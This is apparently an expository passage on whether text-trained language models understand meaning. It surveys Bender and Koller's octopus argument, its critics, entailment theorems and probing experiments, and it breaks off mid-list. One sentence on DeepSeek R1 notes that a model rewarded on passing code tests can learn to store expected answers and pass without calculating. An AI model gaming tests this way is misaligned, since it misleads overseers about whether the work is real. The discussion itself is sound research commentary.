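The newest results come from Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, who adapted the tests to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese and kept only cases on which three native speakers agreed. They report F1, a score that falls both when a system misses hate and when it flags harmless text. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did best in all four languages:

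| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 |
| Gemini | 84.6 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 79.8 |
| Gemma | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 77.3 |

Most models did very well on direct threats, slurs and hateful profanity. They did worst on condemnations that quote or mention hate, and they still had difficulty with negated hate. Ng and colleagues think hateful words determine the models' classifications, much as "awful" seems to have done for the sentiment services of 2019.

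Extra training on real hate speech from social media raised scores in some languages and lowered them in others. Gemma's score rose from 74.5 to 86.2 in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, but fell from 77.0 to 65.0 in Mandarin. Ng and colleagues suspect that the training posts contained too few of the disguised spellings found in the Mandarin tests. If so, the lower score reflects a gap in the extra training, since the model did much better on the same tests beforehand.

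## Form, conventional meaning and communicative intent

A post that quotes a slur to condemn it can contain the same words as a post that uses the slur as an insult, but the writers intend different things. The systems tested on HateCheck often confused the two kinds of post. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) built a theory of meaning on such differences in intent and used it to argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what language means. If they are right, a high score from such a system must have some explanation other than understanding, even if the items contain no shortcut and the system has never seen them.

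*Form* is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes of text or movements of the mouth and hands. A *communicative intent* is what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance, such as informing people, getting them to do something or being sociable. Bender and Koller hold that an intent is always about something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants opened, a bank account or even an imaginary world.

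They define meaning as a relation between the two:

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of intents. The pair $(e, i)$ belongs to $M$ if people can use the expression $e$ to convey the intent $i$. To *understand* an expression is to recover $i$ from $e$.

The *conventional meaning* of an expression is what stays constant in every situation where people use it. Each language has its own relation $C \subseteq E \times S$, which pairs expressions in $E$ with conventional meanings in $S$. Linguists disagree about what these meanings are. Bender and Koller assume only that they have an interpretation, such as a way to check whether they are true in a given situation.

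Suppose a baker says "The oven has broken." The conventional meaning is always that the oven no longer works, but her intent depends on the listener:

| Listener | Communicative intent |
|---|---|
| A customer who wants bread | To explain why there is none |
| An electrician | To ask for a repair |
| An insurer | To claim compensation |

All three pairs belong to $M$, so the sentence alone doesn't determine the intent. The listener has to recover the conventional meaning and then combine it with knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. This can take a lot of work, as in an example Bender and Koller borrow, "Never ask two China trips to the same party", where a "China trip" is a person who has recently been to China. The speaker's intent also need not match the truth, since the baker may be lying about the oven.

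NLI benchmarks mostly test conventional meaning. A typical item doesn't identify a speaker, a listener or a purpose, so there is hardly any intent to recover. A model could score perfectly on MNLI without being tested on much of what Bender and Koller call understanding.

### The argument from form

Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
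2. A language model trained only to predict strings of text has access only to form.
3. Form alone carries too little information for a system to learn that relation.

It follows that such a model can't learn meaning, whether communicative intents or conventional meanings.

The second premise is true by definition, because Bender and Koller use "language model" for any system trained only on string prediction. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that the conclusion also follows from the definition of meaning. This objection seems to go too far, because a reader can sometimes infer things that are outside a text, as when a historian works out the course of a battle from soldiers' letters. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise.

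Bender and Koller defend this premise mainly with thought experiments, including one about a model trained on Java programs but given no examples of them running. They also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio.

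These studies only weakly support a claim about form. Television shows pictures along with the speech, so the children had more than form and still didn't learn, which suggests that they needed interaction. The Mandarin study tested sounds, which are themselves form. Children's needs also seem a poor guide to the limits of a machine that processes billions of words.

### The octopus test

In the best-known thought experiment, A and B are English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

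Many of the messages are small talk about daily life. O can probably continue these exchanges, because the messages are mainly social and only need to be coherent. Bender and Koller use this stage to show that a system can chat convincingly without knowing what its words refer to.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he couldn't build the catapult even if he had the materials. But B had often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well accept it as a meaningful answer, and this stage is meant to show that she alone gives it meaning.

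Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help making a weapon. O now has to connect words to real things and come up with a plan, and he can't. This stage is meant to show that the replies of a system without access to the world will eventually diverge from those of a person.

In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules in books. Searle assumed that the answers would be as good as a Chinese speaker's, whereas Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

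The bear example is an imperfect test of meaning, though. Bender and Koller acknowledge that A's request also requires reasoning and creative thinking, so a person who knows what bears and sticks are might still have no useful advice. And O might have answered well if A and B had often discussed bear attacks. Bender and Koller reply that people keep having new things to communicate, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But this assumes that O can only memorise, and in the story he also has some ability to generalise.

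They concede that memorised replies might earn high scores in evaluations that don't demand perfection. A rare message like the one about the bear would hardly affect the average.

In December 2019, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 A's plea for help against a bear. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six and ten. They argued that this sum was beyond "any pure LM". That prediction was wrong, since Phi-2, a small model that Microsoft trained only to predict text, solved more than half of the new grade-school math problems in GSM1k.

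Bender and Koller could reply that a model can learn sums as patterns in text, without learning what numbers are. They argue similarly about translation. If models trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as models trained on actual translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they say it would follow from their argument that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The same reply could be made about any task that a text-only model masters, so the third premise is hard to test with benchmarks.

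### What readers contribute

A's acceptance of O's reply, "Cool idea, great job!", matters more for benchmarks than the bear example does. English sentences usually come from people who mean something by them, so A assumes that O's reply is meant to communicate something and uses what she knows about B to work out what that might be. People do this even when they know they are talking to a program. Bender and Koller give the example of users who became attached to ELIZA, a simple chat program from 1966.

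A fluent, relevant reply is strong evidence of understanding only if a system without understanding would rarely produce one. O can praise the catapult without understanding it, so his praise is almost no evidence of understanding. A specific suggestion for improving the trigger would be better evidence, because A could test it. When a benchmark relies on people to rate free-text answers, the scores may partly reflect how willing the raters are to make sense of vague ones. Multiple-choice scoring avoids this problem, but it lets models exploit cues in the answer options.

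Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, call long generated texts only "seemingly coherent", because readers interpret them by imagining a writer and what that writer takes for granted. They use the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches together sequences of words according to probability, without reference to meaning.

They give an example of the harm this can do. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's machine translation turned his Arabic post saying "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. Readers of the translation attributed to him a different communicative intent from the one he had.

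None of this shows that a language model's text has no meaning of its own, because A interprets messages in the same way when B really is at the other end of the cable. The reader's impression is poor evidence in both cases, so the claim that the model's text has no meaning has to rest on the argument from form.

### Limits and recommendations

Bender and Koller's argument applies to fewer systems than its conclusion might suggest. They exempt systems whose training data include something besides form, such as photographs matched with text or a listener's eye movements. They also say that NLI datasets go beyond form, because each pair of sentences is labeled with the relation between their meanings. A network fine-tuned on MNLI might therefore learn some aspects of meaning. They rely on experiments by McCoy and colleagues and by Niven and Kao to argue that BERT did not.

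The argument probably doesn't apply to many current chatbots either, since developers often train them further on images or on people's ratings of their answers. The argument doesn't establish how much this training teaches a model about meaning.

Bender and Koller also make five recommendations for judging progress:

1. Be humble about language, and ask whether success on today's tasks leads towards the long-term goal.
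2. Know the limits of each task. The questions in SNLI and SQuAD, for example, are not ones that anybody really wanted to ask about a text.
3. Support the careful creation of new tasks, such as DROP, whose questions require a system to combine facts from different parts of a paragraph, for instance by adding numbers.
4. Test a system on several tasks, because conventional meaning doesn't change from one task to another.
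5. Analyse successes as well as errors, to find out whether the system did well for the right reasons.

The second recommendation includes a useful rule of thumb that a task probably has artifacts if a system scores higher than the annotators' rate of agreement with each other. The best systems now score slightly higher on MNLI than its individual annotators did. But the gold label is a majority vote, so a system that has learned how most people would label a pair can beat the typical annotator without using any artifact. A score above human agreement is therefore a reason to look for artifacts, but it doesn't prove that they exist.

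Testing on several tasks can provide convergent evidence. Bender and Koller give the example of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, but the same cues may help on several of these tasks if the tasks use similar methods.

Bender and colleagues criticize benchmarks more harshly in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They write that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do these tasks, and cite experiments in which researchers removed cues from the test data. Those experiments support a much narrower conclusion, that particular networks relied on cues. Newer models did very well on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's items without the best-known cues.

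Bender and colleagues' argument about wasted effort is stronger. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading language technology conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and much of the field was measuring how well such models did on benchmarks. If a model can pass a test of understanding by manipulating form, researchers learn little from that result about how to build a system that understands. Bender and colleagues would rather researchers studied how models succeed at the tasks.

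They also warn of *documentation debt*, which builds up when developers collect datasets that are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They recommend budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much data as that budget can cover. The field did not adopt this remedy, which would have prevented developers from training on most of the web. But the warning is useful to anyone interpreting a benchmark score, who needs to know whether the test items were in the training data. Researchers can search OLMo's published training data for benchmark items, but users of most commercial models have no way to check.

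A less demanding proposal is the *pre-mortem*, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to possible causes. Bender and colleagues suggest it for evaluating worst cases as well as averages and hand-picked successes. A pre-mortem for O might have led a team to ask what happens when O receives a message about a bear.

### Meaning as conceptual role

People with other theories of meaning have objected to the first premise. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, accuse Bender and Koller of assuming that meaning depends on reference, the connection between a word and the thing it picks out. They point to meaningful expressions that have no referent, such as "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion".

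Concrete words are also hard to define by their referents. We can imagine postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that ants make out of scent. Nobody has considered every possible stamp, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a list of referents can't determine the concept. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

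In *conceptual role theory*, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Similarly, $f = ma$ in physics relates force, mass and acceleration without defining each on its own. On this view, a model that has learned how "stamp", "letter", "payment" and "delivery" are connected has learned part of what "stamp" means. Piantadosi and Hill think text can reveal such relations because people's concepts shaped it, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements.

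They don't claim that models have every part of a concept. In their view, reference is an optional part of a concept's role. O lacks it for "coconut" and doesn't know what coconuts look like, but they regard this as a gap in his concept, like that of a person who doesn't know that water is H₂O.

Bender and Koller have a good reply to some of the examples. Their definition requires a connection to something outside language, which may be abstract or hypothetical, so a perpetual motion machine is not a counterexample. They could also say that paying for a stamp and posting a letter are things people do in the world, even if they require no particular kind of object. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inference-based theories must ground meaning in some interaction with the world.

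A further reply is that relations alone don't determine what they relate. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) uses the word "and" as an example. A sentence of the form "A and B" is true only if both parts are true. Some electrical circuits follow the same pattern, producing a high voltage only if both inputs are high, but their voltages have nothing to do with truth. Following the rules for "and" is therefore not enough to mean "and".

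They extend the point to a whole language with English*, an imaginary language that has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the texts were otherwise the same, a model trained on English* would be identical to one trained on English. This is logically possible, but it requires people who mean something completely different to write exactly the same texts. What they write about would have to follow the same patterns as our world, down to the relations between ovens, bakers and bread. The richer the relations in a text, the harder it is to find another interpretation that fits, so the example of "and" probably makes the problem look worse than it is for a whole language.

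### Reference through a speech community

A different objection grants that meaning requires reference but denies that speakers need contact with the things they talk about. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief about him is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't refer to anyone.

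Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by history. Luke belongs to a speech community whose use of "Peano" traces back to Peano himself, and the ants don't. This is the *externalist* theory of reference, which the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. In one of Putnam's examples, a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to elms with the word "elm", because others in the community know which trees are elms.

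The texts that language models learn from have such a history too. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore take the question to be whether a model belongs to the speech community, and they leave it open. They compare a model to Izzy, an imaginary man who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only by text on a screen. They expect most people would accept that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. But Izzy is a person with wishes, such as getting out of the chamber, which may partly explain the intuition.

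Bender and Koller could accept all of this and keep their conclusion. Mandelkern and Linzen note that whether a word refers is a different question from whether a model has learned what the word refers to. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech will fail a test on trees, even though the word "elm" refers to elms when they use it.

This also limits how much the theory can help interpret benchmarks. If history gives a model's words their reference, GPT-2's words refer just as well as those of a model that gets nearly every item right. Differences in reference can't cause the differences between their scores, so no benchmark score could measure reference on Borsboom and his colleagues' account of validity.

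Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a word's history isn't enough to give it meaning without the speaker's intentions. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Intentions also determine whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that language models have no such intentions because they only learn to predict pieces of text, so their outputs mean nothing. Readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced the text.

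The vector for "bat" that enters the network is the same whatever the word means, but later layers adjust it to the surrounding words, so "bat" has different vectors in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket. This contradicts the part of their case that says a model encodes "bat" as the same vector in every sense.

Experiments can also test whether a model registers other people's intents. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied messages that each presented an object and ended with words such as "It works now." The opening of each message either just shared the news or asked for a critical assessment. A classifier could identify the sender's intent from the models' internal states, even with wording it had never been trained on, though the models didn't always act on that intent. The openings signalled the intent fairly directly, so this is a modest version of what B would do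 for A. The result also doesn't show that the models have intents of their own.

### Whether a benchmark needs a theory of meaning

Experts disagree about which theory is right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language technology researchers polled in 2022 thought a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes a tradition going back to the philosopher Paul Grice in which speakers' intentions determine even which words they have produced. Researchers need to be able to use benchmarks without first settling this dispute.

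Many claims about language models don't depend on what understanding requires. An insurer can test whether a model can tell which claims follow from a policy by comparing its answers with experts' answers. Some failures also count against understanding on almost any theory. When a model in experiments by Mancoridis and colleagues defined a concept correctly and then rejected its own correct example, the relations between its concepts were wrong, and a person relying on its answers would have been misled.

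The theory matters when a developer claims "understanding", because it determines what the test has to include:

| Theory | What a system must have | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Communicative intent | The ability to recover what a speaker wants | Correct responses to the same sentence in different situations |
| Conceptual role | The right relations between concepts | Consistent inferences across many topics, and studies of internal states |
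| Reference through a speech community | Membership of the community | The history of its words and the nature of its intentions, rather than its score |

A broad set of NLI items without shortcut cues could cover much of the construct as a conceptual role theorist defines it, but would leave out most of it as Bender and Koller define it. A test closer to Bender and Koller's definition could present "The oven has broken" several times, changing only who is speaking to whom, and require the model to say what the listener should do. A model that didn't take the situation into account would give the same answer each time and fail most of the items. Because the test would still use only text, it couldn't show that the model can recognise an oven.

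*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that such different tasks can't be compared on a single scale of understanding. That seems right for practical purposes, since a model could do well at the inferences and badly at the baker's intents. Reporting the two results separately would inform people who hold either theory. Averaging them into one "understanding" score would require deciding how much each ability counts.

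## Whether text alone can reveal meaning

Bender and Koller's argument rests mostly on the premise that form carries too little information for a system to learn meaning. They defend this premise with an example from the programming language Java, where a program's meaning is what a computer does when it runs the program. They imagine a language model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs or outputs. The model is then asked to run a new program and give the correct output. Bender and Koller think it clearly couldn't, because the code doesn't include information on how to execute it.

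Other researchers pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short checks of parts of a program. A test for a function that squares numbers might assert that square(7) equals 49, which pairs an input with its output. Bender and Koller accept that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from such tests. But they reply that developers would first have to equip the system to identify and interpret tests, and that this would give it partial *grounding*, a connection between form and something outside form.

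This reply seems weak. Julian Michael points out in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) that a model that predicts the next piece of text will sometimes have to predict the number that a test compares with square(7), and working out the square is usually the best way to do it. The model doesn't need to be told that it is looking at a test. Code also contains weaker clues. Programs use whole numbers to pick items from a list, and these numbers almost always fall within the list's length, which constrains how the arithmetic that produced them works.

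Michael also cautions that a model may be unable to separate programmers' habits in choosing tests from the rules of Java. For example, Java's standard whole numbers end at 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to it gives −2,147,483,648. If programmers rarely tested such sums, a model could learn ordinary addition instead, which would agree with nearly every test it had seen.

### Different readings of the claim

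Michael's essay shows that people on both sides of this debate have been arguing about different claims. They can be set out like this:

| Claim about a system trained only on text | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| It can't have learned meaning, because meaning is a relation to something that text doesn't contain | A better definition of meaning |
| It will fail some test of understanding, even a test conducted entirely in text | Nothing, if we can only run finitely many tests |
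| It lacks some part of meaning that it needs to work out the rest | A system that manages without that part |
| It produces its answers by a different process from the one people use | Evidence about how it generalises |

Bender has defended the claim in the first row by calling it a "category error" to attribute an understanding of meaning to a system that has seen only form. Koller endorsed the claim in the second row in an online discussion of the paper, saying that unrestricted communication would eventually expose such a system. A model that passes a hundred tests doesn't refute Koller's claim, which requires only that a test it would fail exists.

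Single failures are also hard to interpret. A language model learns to continue text, and people don't write about things in proportion to how true or common they are. For example, they mention black sheep disproportionately often because white ones are unremarkable. In an experiment by Allyson Ettinger that Michael describes, BERT's top prediction to complete "A robin is not a" was "robin". This may show that BERT can't process the negation, or only that predicting a likely word is a different task from making a true statement.

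People can explain away successes too. Leora Morgenstern and others proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions about pronouns, as a test of common sense. Asked in 2015 what it would mean if a statistical system passed, she answered that the challenge would then not be the test they had thought it was. Researchers later found artifacts in it, and models now score over 90%, so she was right. But Michael warns that anyone who always answers this way can never learn anything from a test.

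The third claim is the most useful for research, because it raises the question of how much grounding a system needs. Michael illustrates it with a variation on the octopus, O, who listens to messages in a cable. Suppose O has worked out where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but doesn't know what those scales are. He then comes ashore, and A, one of the people sending the messages, shows him examples of colours at both ends of each scale. O can now pick out lavender, although nobody has shown it to him. Michael thinks O must have learned the meaning of "lavender" partly underwater and partly on land.

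In the online discussion, Bender accepted that a "toe hold" combined with the structure of language could in principle take a system a long way. If so, the dispute is about how large the toehold has to be. Some of it may be built into the learner, because every learning system favours some hypotheses over others. The teaching materials *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024) include an exercise in which students explain why the octopus, O, would have a practically infinite number of theories about the messages if he had no preference for simple ones. A general preference for simplicity is very different from a built-in ability to read unit tests, and it would be odd to count that preference as grounding.

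### What a learner can get from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the argument about unit tests into a mathematical problem. Their learner has an ideal source of tests, an *assertion oracle*, which it can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. After a finite number of questions, the learner must settle on a representation of each expression. A second program, without access to the oracle, then takes two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions are equal there. If the second program is always right, the learner has *emulated* the meaning of the language.

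Emulation is possible if each expression keeps the same value wherever it can occur, as in arithmetic without variables. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and represents each expression by the position of the first string that has the same value. Both "2+6" and "4+4" get the position of "8", so the second program can check whether they are equal by comparing their positions.

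If values depend on context, as they do with variables in code and pronouns in English, emulation can be impossible. Merrill and colleagues prove this with a family of languages that differ only in a hidden number $M$, which may be infinite. Each program in these languages states a number $n$ and prints whether $n < M$. Suppose that $M$ is infinite and that 1,000 is the largest $n$ the learner asks about. Every answer is "true", as it would be if $M$ were 1,001. The learner therefore represents the two languages in the same way, so the second program must be wrong about one of them when $n$ is 2,000.

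The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that text is worse than other sources of information. A learner that could run the programs and look at the output would get the same answers the oracle gives and have the same difficulty with $M$. The proof seems to be about the limits of finite evidence in general. It also requires the learner to make no mistakes in infinitely many contexts. If $n$ has an upper limit, as Merrill and colleagues note, the learner can find what it needs to know about $M$ by repeatedly halving the range. With a limit of a million, this takes about 20 questions.

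They make no strong claims about natural language, but expect it to be harder than code. The value of a word like "that" can depend on things the text never mentions, which no oracle of this kind could reveal.

### Entailment in the statistics of text

People usually say what they believe and avoid telling listeners what they already know. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove that, because of these habits, text can contain enough information to determine which sentences entail which others.

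Their simplest version assumes *uniformly truthful* speakers, who choose at random among all the sentences they believe. Let $p(xy)$ be the probability that a text begins with sentence $x$ followed by sentence $y$. Then

$$x \text{ entails } y \iff p(xy) = p(xx).$$

In other words, a speaker who has just said $x$ must be exactly as likely to say $y$ as to repeat $x$. Suppose that John is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two cats, and that speakers know which. They can use three sentences, and they can also stop, which counts as one more choice:

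| John's cats | Sentences the speaker can choose | Probability of each choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | "John has no cats" | 1/2 |
| One | "John has at least one cat" | 1/2 |
| Two | "John has at least one cat", "John has at least two cats" | 1/3 |

To check whether "at least two" entails "at least one", we compare two probabilities. A text can begin with "at least two" only if John has two cats, so

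$$p(\text{two, one}) = \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac1{27}, \qquad p(\text{two, two}) = \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac1{27}.$$

They are equal, so the entailment holds. In the other direction,

$$p(\text{one, two}) = \tfrac1{27} \approx 0.04, \qquad p(\text{one, one}) = \tfrac13\left(\tfrac12\times\tfrac12 + \tfrac13\times\tfrac13\right) = \tfrac{13}{108} \approx 0.12.$$

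These differ because speakers who know that John has one cat can repeat "at least one" but can't add "at least two", so the test correctly finds no entailment.

The calculation recovers a relation between sentences without revealing what a cat is. If John kept dogs and the speakers wrote "dog" instead of "cat", every probability would be the same. The theorem is therefore about structure, so it would satisfy a conceptual role theorist more than someone who thinks meaning requires reference.

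Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues also define *Gricean* speakers, named after Paul Grice, who try to be both informative and brief. If the facts are $w$, the probability that such a speaker says $y$ after $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x, w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha I(y \mid x; w) - c(y)\big),$$

where $I$ is the information that $y$ adds for a listener who already knows $x$, $c$ is the cost of saying $y$ (such as its length), and $\alpha$ is the weight that the speaker gives to information. If $x$ entails $y$, then $y$ adds no information and only its cost matters. The same is true when a speaker repeats $y$ immediately after saying it. Comparing each case with the probability of stopping gives the new test:

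$$x \text{ entails } y \iff \frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{stop})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{stop})}.$$

This assumes we know the exact probabilities. Estimating them by counting sentences takes an enormous amount of text, since almost any sentence of moderate length is rare. Merrill and colleagues estimate that four-word sentences would require about $10^{10}$ training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, and ten-word sentences about $10^{17}$.

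A language model might do better than counting because it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen. On texts generated by simulated Gricean speakers, who had seven possible utterances and three possible states of the world, a simple model based on three-word sequences distinguished entailed pairs from others better than counting did. But the researchers doubted that the test would work on the neural models of 2022, because it depends on the probability of saying the same sentence twice in a row. People hardly ever do that, so training does little to make a model's estimate of that probability accurate.

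### The test on real models

Two years later, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on models including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. Their score was the logarithm of the left side of the equation minus the logarithm of the right side. According to the theory, entailed sentences should score about 0. Neutral ones should score higher, because speakers prefer to say something new.

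The scores distinguished entailed pairs from the rest on four NLI datasets, including MNLI and ANLI, imperfectly but better than chance and better than a baseline that used only sentence length. However, entailed sentences scored higher than the others, the opposite of what the theory predicted, and this was still true when contradictions were left out. Models that were better at predicting text in general also did better on this reversed test. In one model, Pythia-12b, the results on three of the datasets improved sharply at around the same point in training. On sentences built to test "and" and "or", the direction the theory predicted worked better.

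To find out why, Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other texts for sentences that followed from the five sentences before them. Two classifiers had to agree on each case, and people then removed the mistakes. The share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. A Gricean speaker would produce an entailed sentence at most $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%, of the time if a sentence of the same length could have conveyed 10 more units of information. Real writers are therefore at least 50 times as redundant as the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues think this is partly because people explain things, and suggest that a better model of explanation might predict the reversal.

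The experiment is good evidence that predicting text teaches a model something related to entailment, but weaker evidence that it teaches entailment itself. In MNLI, hypotheses that repeat words from the premise tend to be entailed, and language models tend to raise the probability of words that have already appeared. The reversed scores could therefore come from either learned entailment or this tendency to repeat words, and controlling for sentence length doesn't distinguish between the two.

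Someone also had to look at labelled examples to discover which direction the test works in. The labels were needed only to settle a single choice between two options, but a learner with only the text and the original theory would have chosen wrong.

### Looking inside the networks

Other researchers have looked for meaning in the internal states of networks that learned only to predict sequences. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a network called Othello-GPT on millions of randomly generated legal games of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. Each game was a list of the squares played. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet only about 0.01% of its predicted moves were illegal. It did almost as well when its training data excluded every game with a particular opening move,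 so it can't just have memorised games.

To test whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict from the network's internal vectors whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 2% of the time. Probes trained on a network of the same design with random parameters were wrong about 26% of the time, so the best probes' accuracy could not have come from the probes alone.

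A network can contain information without using it, so the researchers also altered the internal vectors until the probe's output indicated that a disc had changed colour. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, even when that board was impossible in a real game. This is strong evidence that the network used a representation of the board to choose its moves.

These results are evidence of structure in the network's vectors. The researchers supplied the labels "black" and "white", and nothing in the network connects the vectors to discs on a table. The structure may also be less complete than the probes suggest. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) adapted networks trained on Othello to new tasks and found signs that the networks treated different boards alike if the same next moves were legal on both.

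In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), Jin and Rinard tested something closer to the Java example. They trained a network to predict the text of programs that move a robot around a grid. Before each program, the text showed the starting and final states of several grids, but not the states in between. As training progressed, probes recovered those intermediate states from the network more and more accurately.

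Jin and Rinard had to rule out the possibility that the network only recorded the commands and the probe learned to interpret them. They changed the commands' meanings, for instance by exchanging left and right, recalculated the robot's states, and trained new probes to predict these states from the same network. If the probes were doing the interpreting, they should have learned the altered meanings just as well. The new probes did worse, which suggests that the network represented the original meanings.

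This result is also evidence about structure. It counts against Bender and Koller's reply about unit tests, because the network learned to use input-output examples although nobody had equipped it to recognise them. But the result doesn't contradict Bender and Koller's original claim about Java, which concerned code without such examples. The unit tests on GitHub are also scattered and incomplete, whereas Jin and Rinard put examples in front of every program.

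*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) reports an experiment much like Michael's story about O and the colours. For example, Patel and Pavlick showed models a few text grids with the word "left", then tested whether the models could use "right". They ran the same kind of test with colour names and the numbers computers use to represent colours. Smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 learned many of the words it was shown and could use some it had not been shown.

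The model's training data might have included web pages that list colour names with their numbers. Patel and Pavlick therefore also tested two altered kinds of world. In the first, they rotated all the directions or colours together, which keeps the relations between them but makes the memorised pairs wrong. In the second, they assigned the words at random. A model that uses the structure should do well in the rotated worlds but not in the random ones, and the largest model did better in the rotated worlds than in the random ones.

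This experiment comes closer to testing reference than the other two, since it measures how easily someone could connect a text-trained model's words to things. But grids and colour codes are also text. The model learned to connect "red" to three numbers, and only people's screens and eyes connect those numbers to the colour. The experiment therefore supports Michael's suggestion that the toehold can be small, but it doesn't show that the model had one.

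### Systems that learn from more than text

Most of this debate assumes that a model has access only to form, which is no longer true of many leading systems. In a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues write that a model's training determines what information it gets about the world. They conclude that scepticism about whether future models can understand language "may be premature", though they also know of no proof that such models could. Developers have since added several kinds of training:

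| Training data | What it adds to text | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Images with captions | How things look | Why anybody would mention them |
| People's ratings of answers | Whether an answer gave a person what they wanted | Whether it was true, if the person couldn't tell |
| Results of actions, such as running a program | What actually happened | Anything outside the tasks used in training |

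Bender and Koller exempt systems with any of these from their argument, but this leaves open how much of a system's language the extra training affects. A photograph of a coconut may help a model with "coconut" and "palm tree", but a picture seems unlikely to teach it "mortgage". If Michael is right about toeholds, the effect could still be large, since a great deal of text connects "mortgage" to houses, money and signatures.

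Ratings may matter more than images for meaning as Bender and Koller define it, because their definition involves communicative intents. When a person writes a request and then rates the answer, the rating carries some information about what the person wanted. This information is limited, often just a preference for one answer over another, but O, the octopus in their thought experiment, never received anything like it.

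DeepSeek trained its R1 model (2025) partly on the results of running code, which the Java model lacked. DeepSeek ran the programs R1 wrote against tests and rewarded the model when they passed. A model trained this way learns from what code does as well as from how it looks. But it can still learn a shortcut, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers and passes the tests without doing the calculation.

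Whether any of this gives a model's words reference is a philosophical question. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the worry that without grounding, a system's representations are "untethered from reality" and have meaning only for the people who interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) address this worry in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They point out that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different things:

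- *Referential* grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about.
- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects words to perception and action.
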